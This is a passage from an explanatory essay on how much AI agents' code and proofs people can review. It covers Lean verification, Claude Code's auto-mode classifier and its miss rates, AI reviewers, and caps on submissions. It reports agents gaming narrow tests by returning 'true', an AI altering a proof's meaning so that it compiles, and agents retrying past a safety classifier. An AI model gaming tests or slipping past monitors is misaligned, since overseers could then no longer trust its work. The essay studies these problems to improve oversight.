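Machines did nearly all the compiling, comparing and checking. People had to make sure that the statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the tools worked. The whole claim is in two of the code's 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code.

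Other statements are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly. But the company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Checking all the lines at 200 an hour would take only about 28 hours, but it requires someone with the right expertise.

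People can also misunderstand what a machine has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 mathematics papers, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument's meaning to get code that compiles. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. A theorem that Lean has accepted can be true even if the written argument has a gap, but someone who reads only the written version hasn't read what Lean checked. The same problem affects a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of its code.

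### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Two proof checkers, Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, accepted the proof, but it was wrong. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report.

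De Moura, who created Lean, still recommends independent checkers, because getting an error past both took two separate bugs. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson is more sceptical. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Both points seem fair. A second checker makes an accidental error less likely to survive, but someone who searches for a gap in both may find one.

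Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and bugs could remain in the software that compiles and runs the checker. The developers therefore added a second version in another programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

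Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks on the Riemann proof. Claude therefore helped write the Riemann proof, one of its checkers and the report on the checking. This would be worrying if anybody had to rely on Claude's judgement, but Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, and other people ran other checkers on the Riemann proof.

### Work without a theorem

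Most of what agents do has no formal statement to check it against. For the invoice bug, a developer could write a rule that tax equals the rate times the taxable amount, rounded to the nearest cent, and a machine could prove that the code follows the rule on every invoice. But someone has to decide which goods are taxable and when to round. If the tax on each of three items is 33.3 cents, the total tax is 99 cents if the shop rounds each line and a dollar if it rounds the total. A proof checker would accept correct code for either rule, and only a person who knows the tax law can tell which one the shop needs.

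The rule would also have to cover everything that could go wrong. Code can calculate every invoice correctly and still show one customer's invoice to another. A proof that the code calculates tax correctly would not reveal this, so somebody would have to think of writing a rule about access too.

Some software has clear rules. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what in a system. According to Lean's website, engineers build a model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They then test whether the production code gives the same results as the model, because the proof doesn't directly cover the code that customers use.

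Machine checking addresses much of the concern about human capacity when a short specification exists, because people can review a page of rules instead of thousands of lines of code. If someone has to write the specification first, that may take as much thought as reviewing the code would have.

### A classifier in place of a prompt

Claude Code's auto mode checks actions without using a specification. Some actions skip the check, such as reading files, which changes nothing, or editing files inside the project, which the developer can review and undo. Most others go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. It makes a quick first decision, tuned to block when in doubt, and then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

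When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

The limit on blocks matters because an agent can try again. In Anthropic's comparison with paid testers, the classifier let through 11% of dangerous commands. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be about 30% after three attempts and 90% after 20. When manual approval returns, something has already gone wrong in the session, which may make the user more careful than usual.

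The classifier's design also trades safety against interruptions. In the March 2026 tests, the careful second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 real dangerous actions, so the 17% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. The problem is again a missing specification, since a request to "clean up" doesn't define what the agent may delete.

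Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked an updated classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. The 17%, 11% and 7% miss rates come from different tests, so they don't show a steady improvement.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is more realistic than a staged test, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

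For individual commands, the evidence is fairly strong that a machine can do better than a typical user clicking through prompts. The classifier's block rate also stayed the same as sessions got longer, while the testers' fell. But auto mode can leave people with more code to review even as it saves them from reviewing commands. Among companies that have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because heavy users are more likely to choose it. If auto mode did cause the increase, the invented team of five would go from 24 changes a day to 30, which is exactly its limit, and its review queue would never settle at a stable length.

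### When the author and reviewer share a model

A language-model reviewer reads a pull request and comments on it much as a colleague would. At Microsoft, 82% of the developers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed had used AI for review, and most of those asked said it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Interviewees said it clears up small problems, leaving people free to think about design and purpose. But 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 35% reported inaccurate comments that often. AI reviewers often lack knowledge that the team never wrote down, such as which of two old patterns new code should follow.

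The researchers also found that none of their four measures of AI use was linked to less difficulty keeping up with the review queue, and that people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. This doesn't show that AI review saves no time, because overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI and might have been further behind without it. But it doesn't support the hope that adding AI reviewers is enough to clear the queue. AI comments also take time to handle, since 89% of developers who responded to them checked whether they were valid or relevant.

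According to Kerner, 47% of respondents to the vendor-sponsored LeadDev survey said their organisations relied on agents to review the agents' own code, and 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging. Many organisations must therefore have both an agent and a person reviewing code. In the same survey, 74% said a human always or usually verified what the AI tool flagged. This catches false alarms but not the faults that the tool missed.

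An agent that misunderstood the tax rules when it wrote the invoice fix may well misunderstand them again when it reviews the fix. If the author's own check misses a share *a* of faults and the reviewer misses a share *b*, then

share that both miss = *a* × *b* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4% of faults. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12%, and if they have exactly the same blind spots, they miss 20% and the second check adds nothing.

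These correlations are invented, but a team can estimate its own by giving both models the same seeded faults and counting how many neither finds. Microsoft developers found it very useful to run several AI passes or several agents on a change, though interviewees noticed that these sometimes caught the same issues. A model from another company might differ more, but checking against different evidence would probably help most. For example, the team could run the new tax code on last year's invoices and compare the results with what accountants approved.

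### Helping people judge

AI can also help a person judge work that they couldn't check alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If one system argues that a 1,000-line change is safe and the other points to a line that exposes customer data, the judge can check that line instead of reading everything. In the paper's idealised model, a judge who could otherwise verify only short proofs can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation. This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge correctly decides the final small point.

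In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges couldn't. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly with debate, compared with 60% in a simple baseline.

Critique is simpler, because a single model points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

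Those experiments used models that are now old, but reviewers have since come to use this kind of help routinely. In the Microsoft survey, 79% of those who described how they used AI for review used it to understand a pull request or guide their reading. The main difficulty now may be forming a judgment independent of that help. Almost half of respondents (46%) worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and overreliance was the only problem with AI review for which developers offered no helpful strategy. Specialists in causal inference showed a similar tendency in Anthropic's trial, mostly adopting the agent's preferred option and then feeling that the recommendation was their own. Debate might reduce this effect by giving the judge an opposing case.

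### Forbidding human review, or requiring it

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how StrongDM's AI team checks its software while forbidding people to review code. The team's agents had learned to cheat on narrow tests, for instance by writing code that always returned "true". The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. Agents run the software through these scenarios using replicas of services such as Slack and Jira. The team measures the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user, often with a model as the judge.

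The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, far more than people could test. If 3,000 random runs produced no failures, the failure rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But that estimate applies only to situations like those in the scenarios, and only if the judge recognises failures. A flaw that lets contractors read private logs could go undetected through any number of runs in which nobody tries to read them. McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, which makes the approach hard to evaluate. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that regulators aren't prepared for this.

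OWASP, a software security non-profit, takes the opposite position. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends that a developer approve every AI-generated change before it merges, and warns against treating an AI's approval as a substitute. It adds that tests provide no independent assurance if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. Defra, the UK's environment department, calls human review essential and requires a second reviewer for security-critical code.

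In August 2026 Debian, a volunteer project that makes a widely used operating system, passed a resolution under which contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it (*General Resolution*, 2026). Debian does not ask for a second person to review the work, though it is often grouped with the organisations that require human review. A proposal to ban AI-assisted work altogether lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144.

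Requiring review doesn't give reviewers more time. If the team of five adopted OWASP's advice while receiving 60 changes a day, it would still have to skim or let the queue grow. The requirement does make somebody responsible, which is valuable when things go wrong. Under StrongDM's rule, at least nobody pretends that people are checking. You can't tell from either rule alone how many faults get through.

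### Checking the checker

The measure 1 − *c* × *d* counts only the faults that people catch. If a machine first catches a share *m* of faults, the share that takes effect is

(1 − *m*) × (1 − *c* × *d*),

where *c* and *d* now describe how well people review the faults that the machine missed. The careless company from the earlier example let 88% of faults through. With a machine that catches 90%, it would let through 8.8%, far fewer than the 37% at the careful company with no machine. If the machine really catches only 50%, the careless company lets through 44% and is worse off than the careful one.

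A good machine check therefore makes an agent less autonomous in the sense that matters for faults. But the agent and its checker together may still run without any person, and the company now has to trust the checker and its own estimate of *m*. People have to find out whether the checker deserves that trust.

Auditing the machine's checks requires a random sample of the work it passed, seeded faults of the most damaging kinds, and auditors who can still recognise a fault after months of leaving the reading to machines. The team should repeat the audit when it changes the model or gives agents a new kind of work. Auditors may also need equipment. Xena's author couldn't compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Few software teams seem ready for such audits, since only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey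 said their organisations tracked defects that reach production. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which gives auditors less to inspect.

Auditing a checker takes much less human time than reviewing everything it passes. By the same calculation as before, finding no faults in 300 randomly chosen changes would put the fault rate below about 1%, whether the machine passed 7,200 changes that year or 720,000. At 40 minutes per change, the audit takes 200 hours in either case. This is the best reason to think that machine checking can loosen the limit imposed by human review capacity.

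However, at a fault rate of 1%, increasing the number of changes from 7,200 to 720,000 increases the number of faults from 72 to 7,200. To be equally confident of no more than 72 faults at the higher volume, a company would have to show that the fault rate was below 0.01%. It would have to audit about 30,000 changes, which would take 20,000 hours, and find no faults.

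## Whether to cap what agents produce

A company that can't spend 20,000 hours auditing its agents' work can also have them produce less. An output cap can limit how much agents generate, how much they submit for review or how much takes effect.

One option is to cap how much code agents write. In *The Human Bottleneck Is a Quality Mechanism*, Phoenix (2026) says a developer who can carefully review 500 lines a day shouldn't let agents write 5,000. This saves the cost of generating code that nobody will read, but it stops the team from generating five solutions and keeping the best.

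With a cap on submission, developers can run as many agents as they like but have to choose which changes are worth a reviewer's time. A cap on release limits what goes live. The most common form is a rule that nothing merges until a person has reviewed it, so the limit depends on how fast reviewers work.

A release rule protects coverage, because every faulty change has to reach a reviewer. It doesn't stop reviewers from skimming when 60 changes are waiting. A submission cap removes the pressure to skim, but by itself it doesn't make anyone read the changes that are submitted. A team that wants few faults to get through probably needs both.

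### Eighteen changes a day

The invented team of five can do 30 reviews a day at 20 minutes each, catching 70% of faults. Suppose it wants to be busy only 80% of the time, so that changes don't wait long. That leaves 24 reviews a day. If a quarter of changes come back after each review, a new change needs 1/0.75 = 1.33 reviews on average, so the team can accept

reviews per day × target utilisation × (1 − share returned) = 30 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 18

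new changes a day. Without allowing for returned changes, it would have accepted 24, which was enough to overload it in the earlier example. Aiming for 90% utilisation would raise the cap to about 20 but double the average time that each round of review takes.

The cap moves with its inputs:

| What changes | New cap |
|---|---|
| Authors check their own work first, and only 15% comes back | 20.4 |
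| Reviewers turn out to need 25 minutes to catch 70% of faults | 14.4 |
| Two of the five reviewers go on holiday | 10.8 |
| Reviewers stop sending back doubtful changes, and only 10% comes back | 21.6 |

The last row shows a flaw in the rule. When reviewers approve doubtful changes, they return a smaller share, which raises the cap and gives them more to review. The cap also rises if they skim and the team counts their faster pace as extra capacity. The 30 in the formula therefore has to be the number of reviews they can do at a tested detection rate, and the team has to keep planting known faults to check that they still meet that rate.

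Payment changes need their own cap because only one of the five reviewers understands the payment system. That person can do six reviews a day, so the same formula allows 3.6 new payment changes a day, or 18 a week. In the earlier example, eight were arriving each day.

### Ways to hold work back

A limit on unfinished items is the easiest to run because nobody needs to recalculate it when reviewers slow down; developers have to wait before they submit more. If each of 20 developers may have two changes open, at most 40 are open at once. By Little's law, if the team finishes 18 a day, the average change stays open for at most about 2.2 days. The limit works less well in a public project because the number of contributors is unlimited.

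A rate limit allows a fixed number of submissions in a period. It is predictable and suits automated sources, such as the runbooks that have daily limits in Meta's RADAR. But it stays the same when a reviewer falls ill, and a long period allows bursts. A source allowed 90 submissions a week could submit them all on Monday morning.

Quotas tied to a track record let reliable sources submit more. But an agent whose faults reviewers miss would also earn a larger quota, so random audits are a better basis for quotas than reviewers' own findings. In public projects, people can also escape a bad record by opening a new account.

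Stopping all new submissions gives reviewers time to recover or clear a backlog. Charging a fee for review makes submitters bear some of its cost. Inside a company, developers could draw on an allowance of review time instead of paying money. The five reviewers' combined ten hours a day would give each of 20 developers 30 minutes a day, and a long change would use more of the allowance than a short one.

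### When to start, tighten and lift a cap

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Australian government commissioned, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. It also recommends monitoring the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate or override, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

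It gives no thresholds. For the team of five, a workable set might be:

- start the cap when more changes arrive than reviewers finish for two weeks running, or when the oldest unreviewed change is more than three days old
- tighten it when the time spent per change drops and no new tool explains the drop, even if the queue is short
- raise it when reviewers have shown that they catch 70% of seeded faults at the higher speed
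- lift it when developers have offered fewer than 18 changes a day for a month

Raising the cap should require stronger evidence than tightening it, because tightening by mistake causes some delay, while raising it by mistake lets through faults that nobody may notice for months. With only 30 seeded faults, a team can't tell a 70% detection rate from 60%, so one good month is weak evidence. The time spent on each change is a cruder sign, but it is available within days.

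The team also has to record the changes that the cap holds back. Once the cap admits only 18 changes a day, the queue and waiting times will look healthy whether developers wanted to submit 20 or 200.

### A limit on reviewers: cervical smears

US law has limited one kind of human review since long before AI agents existed. Cytotechnologists, or screeners, examine slides, mostly of cervical smears, under a microscope for abnormal cells. Congress acted in 1988 after finding that some screeners read so many slides that the risk of misdiagnosis was extremely high, according to *Clarification Regarding Fine Needle Aspiration (FNA) Specimen Adequacy Assessment* (2018), a memo from CMS, the federal agency that oversees laboratories.

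The regulation, as published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows one person to read at most 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Reading 100 slides must take at least eight hours, and someone who screens for only four hours may read at most 50. Laboratories may not use the maximum as a performance target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, based on rechecking 10% of the cases the screener called negative and on how often the two agree about abnormal cases. The supervisor reassesses this limit at least every six months.

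This comes close to the definition of review capacity used here. New York has had a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 for screeners with a good record, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026). Revisions that the state proposed in August 2026 appear to raise the standard limit to 100 and drop the exception.

The best evidence on workload comes from a laboratory in Indiana, where Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed three screeners for eight weeks (*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, 2010). The screeners used an imaging system that picks out 22 areas of each slide for them to examine. They started at their usual speed, then went as fast as they felt was safe, and finally tried to go about 15% faster still. Other staff rescreened every slide.

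| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |

The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent, and combining the three screeners' individual results gives 8.6% for the last figure. The fall is still larger than chance would easily explain. But the study covered three people in one laboratory and had no control group, so it can't establish the exact workload at which detection starts to suffer. A review by Elsheikh found that other research also linked more than about 100 slides a day with poorer detection.

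The screeners found about nine abnormal slides a day at their usual speed and about ten at the fastest. If the extra slides contained abnormalities at the same rate, they should have found 12. Limiting how many slides a screener reads therefore improves the result for each slide read, but slightly fewer abnormalities are found in total unless somebody else reads the other 30. A laboratory can hire another screener or send the slides elsewhere, but it can't reduce the number of smears women need. A company has the further option of having its developers start fewer agents.

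New tools create pressure to raise such limits. When the US Food and Drug Administration approved that imaging system in 2003, it allowed up to 200 slides a day, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Elsheikh and colleagues point out that the highest daily totals in the supporting trial were extrapolated. One screener averaged only 4.5 hours of work a day, and the count was scaled up to eight hours.

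Regulators later changed how slides count. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if the screener then examines the whole slide. If screeners fully examine a fifth of the slides, the average slide counts as 0.7, so a limit of 100 allows about 143 actual slides. The American Society of Cytopathology considers the limit extremely high and recommends averaging no more than 70, according to CAP Today. At the same rate of full examination, that is 100 actual slides.

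A software team that buys a better review tool should test how well reviewers catch errors at the new speed over full working days before raising its cap, rather than relying on a short trial.

### Limits on producers: grants and bug reports

A limit can also apply to the people who send in the work. For example, air traffic managers keep planes on the ground when controllers ahead are too busy. NIH (2025), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications per principal investigator in a calendar year. It said that AI tools had let some investigators submit more than 40 in a single round, which could strain its reviewers. Resubmissions count towards the six, so an applicant can't avoid the limit by submitting a rough draft and revising it later.

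The notice says that its limit of six applications per investigator will affect relatively few people. It doesn't base that number on reviewers' hours, and it reports no results. If thousands of investigators each sent three applications instead of one, they would all be within the limit, but reviewers would have three times as many of their applications to read.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that is used in billions of devices and other programs. Its maintainers review reports of security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report in 2025 took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. Some of them had about three hours a week for curl.

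The project has since tried several ways of reducing the load:

- At the end of January 2026 it stopped paying for reports. Before 2025, more than 15% had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but the share had fallen below 5%, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).
- From 1 July to 3 August it accepted no vulnerability reports at all, so that maintainers could rest. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) also put the next release back by two weeks to leave time for whatever had piled up.
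- In October it cut the number of pull requests that one contributor may have open to two, whether or not the contributor uses AI, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026.
- From 26 October it moved reports of low or medium severity into the open, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes maintainers as overloaded and the change as a survival strategy.

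Reports improved after the payments ended, but Stenberg attributed this to reporters having better AI, not to anything the project had done. His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) describes reports that were both better and more numerous by April. daily.dev's summary of the post puts the share of real vulnerabilities at 15–16%, about what it had been before the slump. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

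The summer closure didn't end the high volume of reports either, and by October about ten were arriving each day. Even at 1.5 hours each, that is 15 hours of work a day for a team that had seven members in 2025. Maintainers may well have come back rested, which was the purpose, but closing for a month only postpones reports that people still want to send.

Other projects restrict who may submit. The open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust and sometimes pauses outside contributions, according to *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay that argues for limiting submissions when reviewers can't keep up. This protects reviewers well, but newcomers need another way to earn trust.

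AI companies could also pace what they send. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Curl had signed up for the service, and many of the reports included suggested fixes. Anthropic rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low-severity and one medium. Sending two reports per working day would have taken more than four weeks. That might have been less daunting, but it would also have delayed telling maintainers about flaws that somebody else could find. Sending everything at once, with the most severe first, seems better as long as maintainers can work through the reports at their own pace.

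| Rule | Whom it limits | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| US limit on cytology slides | Reviewer | Heavier workloads go with missed abnormalities; the study of three screeners didn't test the legal limit itself |
| NIH's six applications a year | Producer | The notice gives no results |
| Curl's end to payments | Producer, by removing a reward | Quality recovered and volume rose, but AI tools improved at the same time |
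| Curl's month without reports | Producer | About ten reports a day were arriving by October |
| Curl's two open pull requests | Producer | No results yet in the announcement |
| Pi's closed pull requests | Producer | *The Final Bottleneck* gives no figures |

None of these cases shows that capping output lowers the share of faults that get through. The cytology research comes closest, because it shows how hurrying affects detection by reviewers. A software team could test a cap directly by applying it in alternate months and planting the same kinds of fault in the months with and without it.

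### What the rules ask

The law on human oversight of AI mostly concerns what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, override their output and stop them. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could perhaps argue that support includes enough time, but the Act doesn't limit how much one person may oversee.

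For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This doubles the work per match but doesn't limit the number of matches. If no staff are added, each check may get half the time.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that fixes an online shop's invoices, for example, probably isn't high-risk.

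UK data protection law gives people extra safeguards when an organisation takes a significant decision about them without meaningful human involvement. It doesn't specify how many decisions a person can take in a day before their involvement stops being meaningful. The Australian recommendations include a maximum load per reviewer, but they come from an outside institute and don't bind the government. The cytology rule is the only one of these that sets a binding limit on how much one person may review.

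### What a cap protects

The main argument for a cap is that it keeps approval meaningful. In interviews, the screeners in Indiana described how speeding up changed their screening. Nobody had given them a quota, but they set one for themselves, and two used a timer. They ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. They stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long, and they felt guilty about thinking less about the patients. A reviewer with 60 changes to clear would probably find most of this familiar.

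A cap also makes the shortage of reviewers visible. Suppose developers want to submit 60 changes a day and the cap is 18. After a month, a manager can see a backlog of more than 800 changes and decide whether to hire reviewers, drop some of the work or accept more risk. Without a cap, overloaded reviewers approve changes quickly, which looks like efficiency.

Phoenix adds that slow human coding used to limit how fast mistakes piled up. Developers who had to work in messy code were slowed down by it and cleaned it up, but developers who delegate to agents may not notice the mess until it is too big to fix. Phoenix gives no data for this opinion, though it fits the finding that agents in one project repeated existing code more than people did.

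### What it costs

The obvious drawback of a cap is lost work. The table compares this loss with the benefit, assuming that 60 changes a day are available, 5% of them are faulty, and a quarter come back for another review after each one. At full capacity, the team of five can handle 22 or 23 new changes a day, and without a cap the rest merge unread. The table also assumes, as in Meta's 2024 test, that the safer half of changes contains only 11.5% of the harmful ones.

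| Policy | Changes merged per day | Faults let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, and reviewers pick changes at random | 60 | 2.2 |
| No cap, and reviewers pick the riskiest changes | 60 | At least 1.1 |
| The safer half merges unread, with a cap of 18 on the riskier half | 48 | 0.8 |
| A cap of 18 on everything | 18 | 0.3 |

Compared with picking changes to review at random, capping everything prevents about two faults a day and holds back about 40 sound changes. It is worth doing if an escaped fault does more than about 20 times as much harm as a sound change does good. But a team with a good risk score has a better alternative, which is to cap only the riskier half. Extending that cap to everything holds back another 30 changes a day and prevents only half a fault, so it is worthwhile only if a fault does more than about 50 times as much harm as a change does good. That could easily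 be true for payments or medical records, but is unlikely for the layout of an internal web page.

These ratios count every held-back change as lost and give all changes equal value. If developers hold back their least useful changes, or submit them the following week, a cap loses less value than the ratios suggest. If the risk score is worse than Meta's, capping the riskier half looks less attractive.

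The table also shows why volume is a poor proxy for risk. Under a simple cap, 18 spelling corrections count the same as 18 changes to the customer database. A cap on the number of changes also gives people a reason to make each one bigger. At 200 lines an hour, the team would need 36 hours to read 18 changes of 400 lines once, instead of the six hours it allows for 18 reviews. The cytology rules address this by counting slides according to the work they need. A software team could likewise count a 200-line change as three, because it takes an hour to read and the team allows 20 minutes per review. Splitting that change into three parts would then bring no advantage.

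Competition is a harder problem. The slide limit applies to every laboratory in the country, and NIH's limit applies to every applicant, so nobody loses out to a rival who ignores it. A software company that caps its own agents could lose business to companies that don't. This is an argument for a common rule where faults hurt people outside the company, but one based on the number of changes would be easy to game and hard to set for companies that do very different work. Requiring companies to measure and report how many seeded faults their reviewers catch would be easier to defend.

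Draft quality may also be the real problem, as some of the evidence from companies suggests. If poor drafts cause most of the load, better agents or self-checks would help more than a cap. But curl's maintainers ended up with more work as the vulnerability reports they received improved, so better quality may not reduce the load. A poor report used to take a few minutes to dismiss, while Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) says that current reports take hours to days and that better ones take longer.

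Pull requests are easier to filter. In January Stenberg wrote that AI-made pull requests weren't a problem for curl, because nobody looked at one until it had passed about 200 automated checks. By October the project had set its limit of two, partly because some contributors didn't seem to understand the code their agents had written. The automated checks evidently weren't enough, though such checks are still worth having because they take none of the reviewers' time.

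### Work that can't wait

Delaying a new feature does little harm, but delaying a vulnerability report leaves users exposed for longer. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that curl can't refuse reports just because AI helped write them, since they are now typically accurate and ignoring them would leave users vulnerable. If reports were capped, the vulnerabilities would still exist, and attackers could use the same tools to look for them.

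For work like this, adding reviewers makes more sense than cutting submissions. Curl's decision to publish minor reports lets more people review them, though it also shows them to attackers. More than 90% of its reports in recent years were below high severity. If that still holds, a day with ten reports leaves about one for the private team. A company could get a similar effect by exempting urgent fixes from the submission cap but still requiring somebody to review them.

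### Blocking release but not generation

For ordinary work, it may be least wasteful to let agents write without limit and block only what nobody has reviewed. The developers can try several approaches, throw most of them away and submit the best 18 changes a day. Agents can test their own work while they wait. A cap on generation would require someone to guess which tasks will turn out well.

This has two weaknesses. The first is that somebody still has to choose the 18, and comparing 60 candidates takes attention even if a machine ranks them first. The second is that finished changes pile up and go out of date as the code around them changes. *The Final Bottleneck* reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, had more than 2,500 pull requests open in early 2026. At 18 a day, the invented team would need more than six months to review that many. When a customer is waiting for a change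 that is already in the pile, a manager may well decide to release it without a review.

The simplest remedy is to let unreviewed changes expire. If nobody chooses a change to review within a week, the system deletes the code and keeps the request. When a reviewer is free, an agent can write the code again in minutes, starting from the current version of the project.
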